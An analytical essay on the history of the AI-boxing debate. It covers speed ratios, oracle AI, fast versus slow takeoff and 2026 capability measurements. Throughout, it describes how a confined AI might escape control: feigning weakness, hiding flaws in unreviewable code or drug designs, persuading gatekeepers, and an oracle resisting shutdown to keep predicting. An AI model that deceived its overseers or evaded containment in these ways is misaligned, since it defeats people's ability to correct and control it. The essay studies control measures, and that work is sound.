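| Thinking-speed ratio | Time inside during one minute outside | Time outside for 170 years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 17 years |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20 months |
| 1 million (Vinge) | 1.9 years | 1.5 hours |
| 60 billion (Yudkowsky) | 116,000 years | 0.09 seconds |

Cutting the ratio from sixty billion to a million delays the escape by an hour and a half. At a ratio of about 20,000, the research takes as long as the waiting, and further reductions give the captors substantially more time. These figures assume the box contains a whole civilisation of researchers, and a single mind at the same speed would take far longer.

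Thinking faster does not make experiments run faster. In 2008, one reader asked how quickly an AI could learn about the world if it needed to run experiments, and perhaps to build the equipment for them first. At Yudkowsky's ratio, an experiment that takes the aliens one day means a wait of more than 160 million years for the humans. The humans avoid much of this waiting by reading about experiments the aliens have already done, as a real AI could with human science, but they still have to wait for the laboratories and the post.

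Those steps are a good place for a defence. Phillip Huggan, another commenter, suggested X-raying the mail for laboratory equipment and guarding biological supplies as closely as plutonium. Others objected that nobody would pay for such measures until it was too late, and that a mind cleverer than the people who designed the safeguards would find another route, since protein machines were only the first route Yudkowsky had thought of. Both objections are reasonable, but a compulsory thirty-day check on every order for custom proteins would still add thirty days to this particular escape, however fast the prisoners thought.

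### Pretending to be stupid

The aliens lose because they never suspect anything. They judge the humans by replies that the humans choose. A slow, simple reply could come from a slow, simple mind or from one that is hiding its ability, and a captor who sees only the reply cannot tell which.

The same difficulty came up when Will Pearson asked for a proof of concept. He proposed giving a program based on a limited form of Solomonoff induction a picture of bent grass, or three frames of a moving ball, to see whether it produced anything like modern physics. He promised to stop work on any AI that passed until he had solved the problem of making it Friendly. Yudkowsky replied that if an AI could play this game, either somebody had already solved that problem or humans were "dead flesh walking". A later commenter added that an AI clever enough to pass would lie about its answer.

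Pearson reasonably pointed out that he could test limited programs without building a full AI. A program too simple to understand the test can't fake its result, and its performance would be some evidence of how much a stronger program could extract from the same data. Yudkowsky's reply applies only to an AI that is already dangerous. If the only acceptable evidence would come from a machine nobody could safely build, the claim about the apple can't be tested.

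The aliens also never use some of the evidence available to them. Because they own the computer, they could look inside the simulation and see a planet full of physicists plotting against them, or notice how much computation takes place between messages. Real engineers might find an AI's internal workings much harder to read than a simulated planet, but they would at least know how large a computer they had given it.

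Most importantly, the aliens could pause the program after each reply and take as long as they liked to write their own, because a program thinks only while its computer is running. The prisoners would then get only as much thinking time as their captors allowed, so the difference in speed would hardly matter. Pausing does make an AI less useful, because it can't work through the night while its supervisors are away.

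### Ratios of 10 and 100

Writing speed gives a rough idea of a more ordinary gap in speed. Suppose a language model, a program that produces text, writes 100 words a second. A person who reads 250 words a minute is 24 times slower, and one who types 40 words a minute is 150 times slower. Ratios between 10 and 100 are easy to picture, but fast writing is not the same as fast thinking, since a person may get further in one considered sentence than a program does in a page.

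If the AI thinks 100 times as fast as the gatekeeper, it gets more than an hour and a half of thought while he spends a minute on a reply. It could draft several answers, imagine his reaction to each and choose the best. If he sleeps on a decision for eight hours and leaves the machine on, it has 33 days to prepare for the morning. At 10 times his speed, it has a little over three days. The AI therefore still has a considerable advantage in conversation, though people can resist even a formidable human negotiator who has had a month to prepare.

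The jailers can also add people. In an hour, a hundred people put in as many hours of thought as one AI running a hundred times faster than a person, although they may struggle to combine their efforts. The AI's owners could also run many copies of it, and probably would if it were useful.

At these ratios, the prisoners can no longer finish before anyone notices. They have to keep up their pretence for the 20 months or 17 years that their research takes, while the captors study them. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that something gives them away, they have a 97 per cent chance of staying hidden for three days, but only about one chance in 500 of staying hidden for 20 months. A slower prisoner therefore depends much more on its captors' inability to judge it.

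The prisoners in "That Alien Message" must work out the outside world for themselves, but an AI that had already read most of human science would have much less to discover. If its reading cut the 170 years of research to one, an AI that thought 100 times as fast as its jailers would finish the work in less than four days of their time.

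## "Dreams of Friendliness", 2008: why answers alone were not thought safe

The humans in "That Alien Message" needed an internet connection to escape. A more careful captor might keep an AI offline and use it only to answer questions. Such an AI is called an oracle, a name Bostrom suggested, according to LessWrong's reference page *Oracle AI*. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for oracles in a conversation published as Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011). He argued that if people can design a computer to calculate how the world would respond to different actions, they should also be able to design it to report the results without acting on them.

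Yudkowsky had heard the oracle proposal many times before he argued against it in *Dreams of Friendliness*, posted on Overcoming Bias on 31 August 2008. He wrote that people who reinvented the idea usually began by saying that an oracle wouldn't need to be Friendly because it wouldn't need any goals. If they were right, most of the case against boxing would not apply to oracles, since an AI without goals has no reason to persuade its gatekeeper or look for a way out.

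### Finding an answer

Yudkowsky replied that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what to learn, work out what its data mean, and pick one answer from all the possible ones. An AI that became superintelligent by rewriting its own code would also have to find the few changes that would improve it. He thought people overlook this because answering a question feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" isn't aware of wanting anything, but they bought the watch because they wanted one, and curiosity led them to learn to turn their head when they were a crawling baby.

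Suppose doctors ask an oracle to design a protein that stops a certain disease. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so there are 20¹⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁵, possible chains of 150. Suppose, generously, that 10²⁵ of them would work. The oracle then has to find one of the working chains, which make up only one in 10¹⁷⁰ of the total. Finding one by chance is as unlikely as calling 565 coin tosses correctly. Yudkowsky measured the power of an optimisation process in this way, by how small a target it can hit in a large space, and he considered powerful ones dangerous to be near.

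The argument establishes that an oracle must search, but anyone trying to confine it also needs to know what it searches through. A program that searches only protein sequences can't discover that seizing more computers would help, because its search doesn't include such actions. A program that also plans how to gather knowledge and improve itself, which is the kind Yudkowsky had in mind, might discover this. One later commenter objected that a toaster toasts because it can't do anything else, and that Google's search engine is a complex system built for one purpose, not a general problem-solver held back by a goal.

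In the comments, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, suggested an oracle that would not plan at all. It would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt. People would then read off what they wanted to know, such as the chance of one event given another. Legg compared it to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer. (A method that predicts data well can also compress it.) He thought the danger was that people might notice the machine would predict better if it could collect its own data, and then keep modifying it until it was no longer passive.

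Yudkowsky asked what a machine that only answered questions would have to contain. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, it might have to run one as part of its model, and that AI could try to break out of the model or tempt whoever read the results. If the machine searched through arbitrary programs for the best predictor, the program it chose might be a self-improving AI. Legg agreed that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, and said his machine would use a fixed statistical method. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws, and said that if not, it fell well short of an oracle. Legg thought a variant might approximate the laws' effect, and that even a lesser machine could be valuable, citing Jim Simons, who had made $3 billion the year before from a company that used computers to find patterns in financial markets.

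Legg therefore kept his machine passive by giving up some of its power, and the exchange left open how much he had to give up. Another commenter, Vladimir, guessed that a system becomes dangerous when it models its own hardware and the outside world as parts of one computation, because it would then treat using someone else's computer as another way to finish the calculation. He admitted that he was missing important parts of the puzzle.

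Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, revives Legg's side of the dispute. As Robert Wiblin describes it, Bengio would train a system to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language, instead of predicting what a person would say next. The result would be a predictor with no goals, like a weather model. If such training works, it could give people a useful oracle without the goals that worried Yudkowsky, but it would not change what people do with the answers.

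### An AI that affects nothing

In Yudkowsky's account of the usual conversation, the person proposing the oracle eventually accepts that it needs a goal and tries to write a harmless one. Under this goal, the AI must affect the world only by talking to its programmers through the proper channel, and any other effect counts as infinitely bad.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI would break this rule by thinking. Electrons move through its transistors and the head of its hard drive swings back and forth, which changes its gravitational pull on everything nearby. He claimed that this could move things outside the computer by whole neutron diameters. The figure is about right. If a 10-gram part moves one centimetre closer to an object a metre away, the object's acceleration changes by

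2Gmd/r³ = 2 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.01 × 0.01 / 1³ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres per second squared.

In one second, that shifts a freely moving object by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, or four neutron diameters. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small disturbances can grow into large ones. (A reader added that programmers used to make the much larger drives of earlier years creep across the floor, and even raced them.)

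Every action the AI could take therefore has a value of minus infinity. The rule would fail even if forbidden effects were only possible rather than certain, because any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an expected value of minus infinity. Since all actions then have the same value, the AI has no reason to answer a question rather than do something else.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the idea, though he had heard people suggest it. The penalty could be made finite, and a threshold could exempt effects as small as the hard drive's gravity. But someone would still have to define which effects count, and the AI's answers are supposed to have large effects. He did not deny that people could build an oracle, but he thought that making an AI do nothing except answer the programmers' questions, in the way they meant them, was already a hard problem in Friendly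 AI. The gravity example supports that conclusion, but it does not suggest that an AI could steer a hurricane with its hard drive.

### When the reader can check

An oracle that only answered questions would still change the world through the people who read its answers. Tim Tyler wrote in the comments that an oracle "has rather obvious actuators: it produces advice" (an actuator is the part of a machine that moves things). Yudkowsky worried that people have enough trouble with technologies they are clever enough to invent, and that an oracle would give them some that no human could have invented. A Friendly AI acting in the world would consider the consequences of its actions, but an oracle might not consider the consequences of its answers or warn anyone about them.

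The harm an answer can do depends largely on what readers can find out before they use it. The doctors could narrow their question to which of 1,000 approved medicines would help against the disease. They can test the oracle's choice in a trial, and they already know most of its side effects from years of use. If the medicine doesn't work, they have lost some time and money. If three of the thousand would work, the oracle's influence is limited to which of the three they use.

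When asked for a new protein, the oracle chooses among 10²⁵ designs that would all satisfy the request, and the doctors can check only some properties of the one it chooses. They can confirm in the laboratory that the protein attacks its target, and then give it to 3,000 patients. If none has a serious reaction, the doctors can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. That rate still allows up to about 10,000 serious reactions among ten million later patients, and a two-year trial can't detect a harm that takes ten years to appear.

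Regulators accept that drugs designed by human chemists may also have hidden flaws, but nobody selected those flaws for their ability to pass the tests. Suppose that one in a thousand of the designs that would stop the disease also does serious harm, which makes 10²² harmful designs, and that doctors run ten independent tests, each of which misses a tenth of them. A chemist who happens on a harmful design has only one chance in ten billion of getting it through all ten tests. But the tests would still miss about a trillion harmful designs in total, and an oracle that understood the tests and was trying to do harm could choose any of them.

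An oracle with no preference among the working designs would be in the same position as the chemist. On these numbers, only about one in ten trillion of the designs that pass the tests is harmful, so the oracle would be very unlikely to pick one by accident. The danger therefore comes from an oracle with some further aim, or from a search that favours harmful designs for another reason. For example, the most powerful drugs might also be the most harmful, and an oracle told to find the most powerful one would then find a harmful one even if harm was not its aim.

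Two later commenters argued over nearly the same case. One imagined an oracle in one room and a team of scientists in another, both giving the same answers to questions about proteins. He asked why the oracle's room should be considered more dangerous, since in either case society must decide how to use what it learns. The other asked what would happen if the oracle produced a protein that met the request but destroyed the world. Scientists would probably notice the danger and mention it, since they presumably want to go on living. The first commenter replied that an AI without goals has no motive to fool anyone, and that people already know to be careful with results from databases and search engines.

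He was right that the same answer is equally dangerous whether it comes from a team of scientists or an oracle. But the doctors have no guarantee that both would give the same answer. The scientists can also explain how they reached their design and what worried them along the way, whereas an oracle might supply only the design.

Sometimes the doctors can't check the answer in any useful way. The oracle might recommend engineered cells that multiply inside the patient and alter the treatment as they go, controlled by a program that nobody understands. The doctors could learn what the cells do over ten years only by releasing them and waiting. A commenter gave a farming example, in which someone asks how to harvest grain more efficiently and the oracle tells them to build a robot, offering to supply the design and software. Whoever runs the software may have let the AI out of the box. Brown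 had warned the Extropians in 1998 that anything a superintelligence produced would be a trap, and nobody could tell whether he was right about an answer like this.

The output claim therefore depends on how much harder an answer is to check than to produce, which is different from how much smarter the AI is than its jailers. Finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number is far beyond any published method, but a laptop can multiply them in an instant, so no oracle, however intelligent, can pass off a wrong pair as the right one.

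An AI no cleverer than its readers can also write more than they can check. Suppose an AI as good as a competent programmer writes 300,000 lines of code overnight. An engineer who can properly review 200 lines an hour would need 1,500 hours, or nearly 38 working weeks. The AI could hide something in the code without superhuman insight, because its readers would probably give up long before the end. This could happen in a slow takeoff as easily as in a fast one.

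Checking answers protects readers from false ones, but true answers can also do harm. The prime factors of a number used for encryption, for example, would let anyone who had them read the encrypted messages. Another reader of the post imagined someone asking a Friendly oracle how to take over the world and getting an answer that worked. Yudkowsky's preferred oracle could refuse such a question, but to do so it would have to understand the consequences of its answers and care about them.

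Predictions cause a further difficulty because people who act on them can make them come true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted oracle that predicts a rise in the stock market. People buy, and prices rise. If it had predicted a fall, people would have sold and prices would have fallen. Either prediction would have been accurate, so a reward for accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle makes. An oracle could also keep a small company's drug from reaching patients by predicting that it never will. If investors withdrew because of the prediction and the company abandoned its trial, the prediction would turn out to be accurate.

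### Would an oracle ask to leave?

Tyler thought that keeping humans in the loop would make an oracle a very slow way to act on the world. Its owners might soon face an army of robots built by a less scrupulous rival, while their own AI was "screaming to be let out of its box" to save them. Another commenter found this contradictory, since an oracle wouldn't care about the robots and would answer only the questions it was asked.

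Tyler replied that this depended on what the oracle valued. If it valued its total number of correct predictions, it might have a strong reason to prevent the invasion, because the robots might switch it off. An oracle that made 1,000 correct predictions a day would miss out on 365,000 for each year it was off. If it valued only the accuracy of its current answer, it would lose nothing when the robots arrived. The second kind of oracle would be much safer, provided its builders could reliably give it that goal.

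But the oracle may not need to care. A third commenter rewrote Tyler's scene so that the owners ask how to survive, and the oracle tells them that they will lose unless they quickly run 300,000 lines of code for an AI that can act. Somebody else observed that the correct answer to many questions about the most efficient way to do something is "Put me in charge of it." These answers might be honest. The owners' question leads to the release, as the visitors' requests did in Feynman's story, and the gatekeeper has to tell good advice to release an AI from bad advice, which is hard.

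The race that Rogers had described on SL4 determines how soon a rival would overtake the oracle's owners. One reader concluded that a safe AI would be dangerous because it was safe, and that people would have to rush when they most needed to think carefully. A later commenter answered that if researchers can't cooperate, Friendly AI has no hope either, and if they can, they could agree to build only oracles. Another objected that nobody knows which researchers would have to join the agreement. Even so, the argument about cooperation shows that competition is a problem for every cautious design, including Yudkowsky's own.

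A commenter named Peter complained that Yudkowsky hadn't considered the best possible oracle. He asked whether Bostrom's version would restrict the kinds of question people could ask, or would use a language as precise as computer code. Yudkowsky answered that the best version was a Friendly oracle, built without skipping any of the hard problems, that would check the distant effects of its own answers. The remaining question was how much safety its builders would gain by also limiting it to answering questions. Another reader had suggested "another two bits of safety" on top of the 50 that the theory provided. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, two more would cut it to a quarter. Yudkowsky said he reconsidered the question every year or so, because Bostrom thought oracles might be important and he did not disagree with Bostrom lightly.

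### The Oxford verdict

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addressed the question at greater length. His *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts much of the forum argument. Armstrong thought of an advanced oracle as a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. It could find each gatekeeper's weaknesses and exploit rivalries within their institution. Even well-meaning gatekeepers would be vulnerable, because it could offer them a world without poverty, disease or war. It could also supply brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills", the kind of flaw that the doctors' ten tests might miss. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off. Armstrong concluded that a box alone does not make a superintelligence safe.

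He still held that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AIs. His first reason was that physical confinement leaves an AI able to persuade people but removes the many other ways it could escape if it had access to factories. This is hard to dispute if we compare the same AI with and without a box. Anything it can do inside the box it could also do outside, so confinement doesn't make the worst it can do any worse.

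A box may not make an AI safer overall if its builders rely on it and neglect the AI's goals. Suppose an unboxed AI with carefully designed goals has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a box would prevent half of such disasters. If the builders neglect the goals because they have a box, the chance might rise to 30 per cent without the box and 15 per cent with it, so they would have been safer with the careful design and no box. Yudkowsky was partly objecting to this kind of neglect when he criticised people who thought an oracle needn't be Friendly.

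Armstrong's second reason was that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give a free-acting AI different values, but all of them would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. As he put it, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi doesn't matter for a safe oracle. If he was right, rival groups would also agree more easily on oracles than on any other design, which supports the commenter's hope that researchers would cooperate.

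But an oracle that is safe in this sense would answer Hitler as accurately as it answered Gandhi. It could also tell the doctors truthfully that a protein stops the disease and omit a side effect they hadn't asked about. To prevent such outcomes, the builders need an oracle that cares about the consequences of its answers. Armstrong discussed giving an oracle a goal that was provably harmless to people. He found the problem "not much simpler" than for a general AI, and added that anyone who could solve it could most likely build a Friendly AI as well. He and Yudkowsky agreed on that point. Armstrong's claim that oracles are easier applies to the more modest aim of getting truthful answers from inside a box.

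He also argued that a box gives people more ways to add controls, and that imperfect precautions are still worth having. He therefore thought there were strong reasons to steer research on highly intelligent AI towards oracles, although he had found the available methods of control discouraging. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a longer paper he wrote with Sandberg and Bostrom, was more guarded. According to the *Oracle AI* page's summary, it concluded that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act.

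The dependence Armstrong feared could grow even if the oracle always told the truth. After 50 excellent drugs, patients waiting for the next one would ask why they had to wait for another two-year trial. If regulators gave in and shortened it, they would have less evidence about the 51st drug than they had about the first.

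## Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast the gap would open, 2008

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast AIs would improve. They seldom mentioned boxes, but the gap claim depends on the answer. So does whether a jailer can safely rely on trials, inspections and delays. These all take time, and the jailer assumes that the AI will be about as capable when an inspection ends as when it began.

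Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", which the two men called "foom". He thought it would take weeks or hours, not years or decades, and would happen inside one project, whose AI would end up far smarter than anything else around. The people trying to contain that AI would then have little time to learn, and might find that no one else had an AI good enough to help them.

### Improving the improver

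Yudkowsky argued from history that whatever did the improving had stayed roughly constant while its products got better. Natural selection built animal brains, but the brains hardly changed how natural selection worked. Human brains then built science and technology, but nobody rewired the brain to do better science. An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern, because each improvement could also make it better at finding the next one.

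He compared the difference to that between spending and reinvesting the interest on a $100 bond that pays $10 a year. After fifty years, an owner who spends the interest has collected $500, while one who reinvests it at the same rate owns about $11,700 worth of bonds. Spending the interest gives dy/dt = m, a straight line, while reinvesting it gives dy/dt = m × y, whose solution is an exponential curve.

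Yudkowsky used an analogy from nuclear physics to show that feedback can also die out. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, it releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 others, the reaction fades, and if it leads to 1.0006, the reaction grows. After 10,000 rounds, a thousand neutrons would have dwindled to two or three in the first case and multiplied to about 400,000 in the second. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would be equally sensitive to small differences. EURISKO had improved some of its own rules and then stalled, but a better program might cross the threshold and improve explosively. A smooth rise at a pace people could follow would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

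Yudkowsky drew on evolution to argue that returns would not diminish too quickly. He saw no sign that natural selection, though a blind search, had slowed down on the way to human intelligence. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. If blind search could get that far without meeting a barrier, he saw little reason for an intelligent designer to meet one just above the human level. His argument makes such a barrier look unlikely, but it is weak evidence of how long each step would take an AI, since the human brain took millions of years to evolve.

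Yudkowsky also thought that an AI might suddenly acquire more hardware. He imagined one that runs on a thousand processors and calculates that its planned improvements will take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or rents more. He allowed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself, but the fifty years would still shrink to five. A box helps against this kind of jump, because an AI on a sealed machine can't take over or rent other computers, but it doesn't stop the AI from finding better ways to use the hardware it already has.

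Yudkowsky had admitted that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff in numbers. In the comments on his *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a reader named Phil asked how he could then expect it to take an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that predicting an asteroid's exact path is different from estimating how small a window it must pass through to hit the Earth. He argued that most possible speeds are either much slower or much faster than human timescales, so he expected that an AI would "not hit the human timescale keyhole".

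Phil replied that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people would do all the work on it, possibly for many years, and it would depend on the human economy for parts even after that. This is the better argument for the early stages, since human engineers set the pace of AI research, whereas an asteroid has no connection with the Earth until it arrives. Another reader pointed out that m in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value and asked why he didn't estimate it. The value matters because growth through feedback can be slow. Money reinvested at 2 per cent a year, for example, takes 35 years to double.

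### Many small advances

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who came close to trying what Yudkowsky feared. In 1962 Engelbart proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. Although he was years ahead of almost everyone, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed, without having become dramatically more productive even at making tools.

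Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ideas, and that these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought the same was true of AI, where a system's knowledge would matter more than its basic design. If so, AIs would improve mostly by accumulating knowledge, and a project that shared with others would beat one that started from scratch.

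Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools made Engelbart's engineers only slightly faster at making the next tools. An AI, he argued, would be redesigning the mind that did the engineering. This explains Engelbart's failure, but it assumes that redesigning a mind gives much stronger feedback. That was the point in dispute, and nobody in 2008 had an AI that could redesign its own mind.

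Hanson tried to estimate what Yudkowsky's scenario would require. He imagined twenty deep insights about how to design an AI, each of which doubled its effectiveness and made it just capable enough to find the next. Together they would multiply its effectiveness by 2²⁰, or about a million. He considered even that nowhere near enough, and he had seen no sign of such a series in AI research, where people mostly rearranged a few old ideas. He added that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the total usually still grows at a steady exponential rate. Anyone who considers only two of these factors and ignores what limits them can make growth appear to become infinite.

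Hanson still thought, based on the history of farming and industry, that people should watch for a transition lasting several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred to a thousand times faster. If it doubles about every fifteen years now, it would then double every five to fifty-five days. The two men disagreed more about whether people would see the change coming and share in it than about whether the world would eventually change very fast.

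### One project or many

Yudkowsky's best argument that a single project would pull ahead was that AIs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that see the same apple form their own internal concepts of it, and neither can simply copy the other's. If their designs differ, they can't easily exchange improvements to their code either. An AI's improvements would therefore stay with it and compound, while its rivals had to repeat the work.

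Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin with many different designs and then settle on common standards. Early cars, for example, included steam-powered ones. Researchers might build incompatible systems because they wanted to publish papers, but companies with customers had good reasons to make their products work together. Leaked information would also let competitors copy whoever was ahead.

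An AI would be easier to confine if many AIs advanced together than if one pulled far ahead, because people could use AIs about as capable as the confined one to check its code, read its messages and look for leaks. But Yudkowsky pointed out that even if AIs kept pace with one another, humans might be left behind, because AIs could trade improvements that nobody could install in a human brain. Hanson answered that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to destroy humans without damaging those institutions. This may be a reason for AIs to leave people alone, but it doesn't ensure that the AIs used as guards would side with people rather than with the confined AI. People would have to test the guards' loyalty while people could still understand how those AIs worked.

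### What the jailers could learn

Hanson found the timescale the hardest part of Yudkowsky's position to accept, because it was so much shorter than the time other teams would need to react. He asked whether an AI's creators could slow its growth as it approached human level and see what it wanted. He wrote that if every project agreed the danger was serious, they would isolate their creations, test their values and develop them slowly enough to keep track. He expected failures to come mainly from the project leaders who most overestimated their control over their AIs.

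Yudkowsky didn't think testing would solve the problem. He argued that you can't tell much from how an AI behaves while it is weak about how it will behave once it is strong, because it will then face choices that no test presented. It would also have to rewrite itself perhaps a billion times without changing its goals, and he wanted mathematics that could guarantee this. Hanson asked him to explain why watching an AI develop through near-human levels would reveal nothing useful about its later values.

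Yudkowsky's objection applies mainly to what the jailers could learn about an AI's goals, though, and less to what they could learn about the box. A weak AI's good behavior is poor evidence about the goals of its successors. But if a weak AI escapes through a flaw in the network equipment, the jailers can repair the flaw before they build a stronger AI, whatever the weak one wanted. Slow growth therefore helps them improve the box more than it helps them judge when it is safe to let an AI out.

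Speed matters even to the first of these jailers because their repairs have to keep up with the AI's growth. If growth is slow, each AI is only somewhat more capable than the last, so most of what the jailers learned still applies, and they can use many copies of the previous model to guard the new one. If growth is fast enough, they get neither the practice nor the guards. The gap claim describes this fast case, and Yudkowsky warned that "You can't count on warning, or time to react."

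Slow growth gives a warning only if somebody notices it. Another commenter on *Hard Takeoff* thought a six-month takeoff would still be too fast for people, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. A longer wait makes discovery more likely, as it did for the slower prisoners in "That Alien Message", but owners who have contained twenty weak AIs without trouble may stop looking.

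### Six doublings

Suppose an AI starts out as capable as its jailers. To become 64 times as capable, it has to double its ability six times, which takes two years if each doubling takes four months, or six days if each takes a day. Now suppose the jailers hold a security review every 30 days, at which they attack their own box, examine the AI and decide what to repair.

| Time to double | Time to reach 64 times | Growth between reviews | Reviews during the rise |
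|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 years | 1.2 times | about 24 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 2 times | about 6 |
| 1 week | 6 weeks | 20 times | 1 or 2 |
| 1 day | 6 days | a billion times | 0 or 1 |

At four months a doubling, the AI gains about 19 per cent between reviews, and the jailers can afford to find a serious leak and take six weeks to fix it. At a day a doubling, there is only a one-in-five chance that any review falls within the six days. Even that review would come too late for a repair that took a week. (The billion in the last row is only what the arithmetic gives if nothing slows the AI down.)

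The jailers could also slow the AI down by stopping it whenever its ability doubles and restarting it only after a review. With reviews 30 days apart, the six-day rise would take about six months. This is a stricter form of Hanson's suggestion. It works however fast the AI would otherwise improve, provided that the jailers can tell when its ability has doubled and that no rival keeps going while they pause.

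But "64 times as capable" is as unclear as the "n times smarter" that Finlayson questioned in 1999. It could mean that an AI runs 64 times as fast, does the work of 64 people, or completes tasks that take a person 64 times as long. Yudkowsky remarked that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. Hanson doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could capture most of what different AIs could do. A jailer needs to know about particular skills, such as finding software flaws, deceiving examiners and persuading guards. An AI might be far better than its jailers at one of these and only equal to them at another, and an average would not show that it had the skill it needed to escape.

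### From 2008 to the measurements of 2026

Paul Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added others. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says Christiano took over the gradualist side. Hanson's version of the gradualist argument had become less relevant because he expected the first such AIs to be computer copies of human brains, and machine learning had advanced much faster than brain copying.

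Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Yudkowsky objected that output might keep growing at an ordinary rate until an AI suddenly killed everyone. In that case, people trying to contain an AI would get no warning from watching the economy.

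Yudkowsky also said in 2008 that it would count against his view if programmers with only a partial understanding of intelligence pushed an AI smoothly up to average human ability while it remained unable to improve itself. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise but could not rule it out. AI up to the mid-2020s followed roughly this path, driven by people and growing amounts of computing power. He later said that AI had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had pictured when he argued with Hanson. This is a reason to be cautious about his forecast of a sudden rise, but it does not justify confidence that progress will be slow.

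METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI can complete 50 per cent of the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025. Six doublings at 89 days take about a year and a half. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a slower doubling time of 4.2 months, based on tasks that an AI completes 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, six doublings take 25 months, close to the first row of the table.

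METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems have reached that range. The measure could therefore miss a sharp acceleration when the people containing an AI most need to see it. A 50% success rate is also a poor guide to security. An AI that can try to escape many times may need to succeed only once, so the people containing it should worry about longer and harder tasks that it completes one time in a hundred.

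The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its data from September 2026 show the best score rising steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024, but the scale has no natural unit of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability for its calculations as e raised to the power of the index. By that convention, a 64-fold increase in capability is only 4.2 points, or less than four months' progress, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would be nearly nine million times as capable. The paper's main result doesn't depend on the convention, but someone guarding a confined AI who asked when it would be 64 times as capable could be told four months or two years for the same progress, depending on the convention used.

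### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues studied Yudkowsky's question about feedback using data he didn't have. Better training methods produce more capable AIs, which help researchers find still better methods. The economists asked whether this loop could keep speeding up AI progress without more researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Their test multiplies the strengths of the links in the loop. They estimate that research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both been growing about threefold a year, which gives the first link a strength of 1. The index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency. If one more index point raises research effort by a proportion r, the loop sustains an acceleration when

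1 × 6.5 × r > 1, or r > 0.15.

So each additional point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points between the two Claude models, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The strength of the whole loop is then about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. To reach it over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

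The true figure could well be lower. The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate, and the economists think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineering is also only part of research, which needs computing power for experiments.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the engineers' productivity went from 1 to 1.5 over the first eight points and from 1.5 to 4 over the last eight, the later gain would be about 13 per cent a point, not far below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

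Their model supports part of Yudkowsky's argument. If nobody adds researchers or computing power, steady exponential growth requires feedback of exactly the right strength. Growth fizzles out if the feedback is weaker and accelerates if it is stronger, as with his neutrons. But the acceleration doesn't have to happen within days or weeks. Suppose the efficiency of training methods triples each year at first, and its growth rate rises only as the 0.1 power of efficiency. The growth rate would then take about four and a half years to double. If it rose in direct proportion to efficiency, it would double in five and a half months, and the curve would reach infinity in under a year. The jailers' prospects therefore depend on how far the feedback exceeds the threshold, which nobody has measured.

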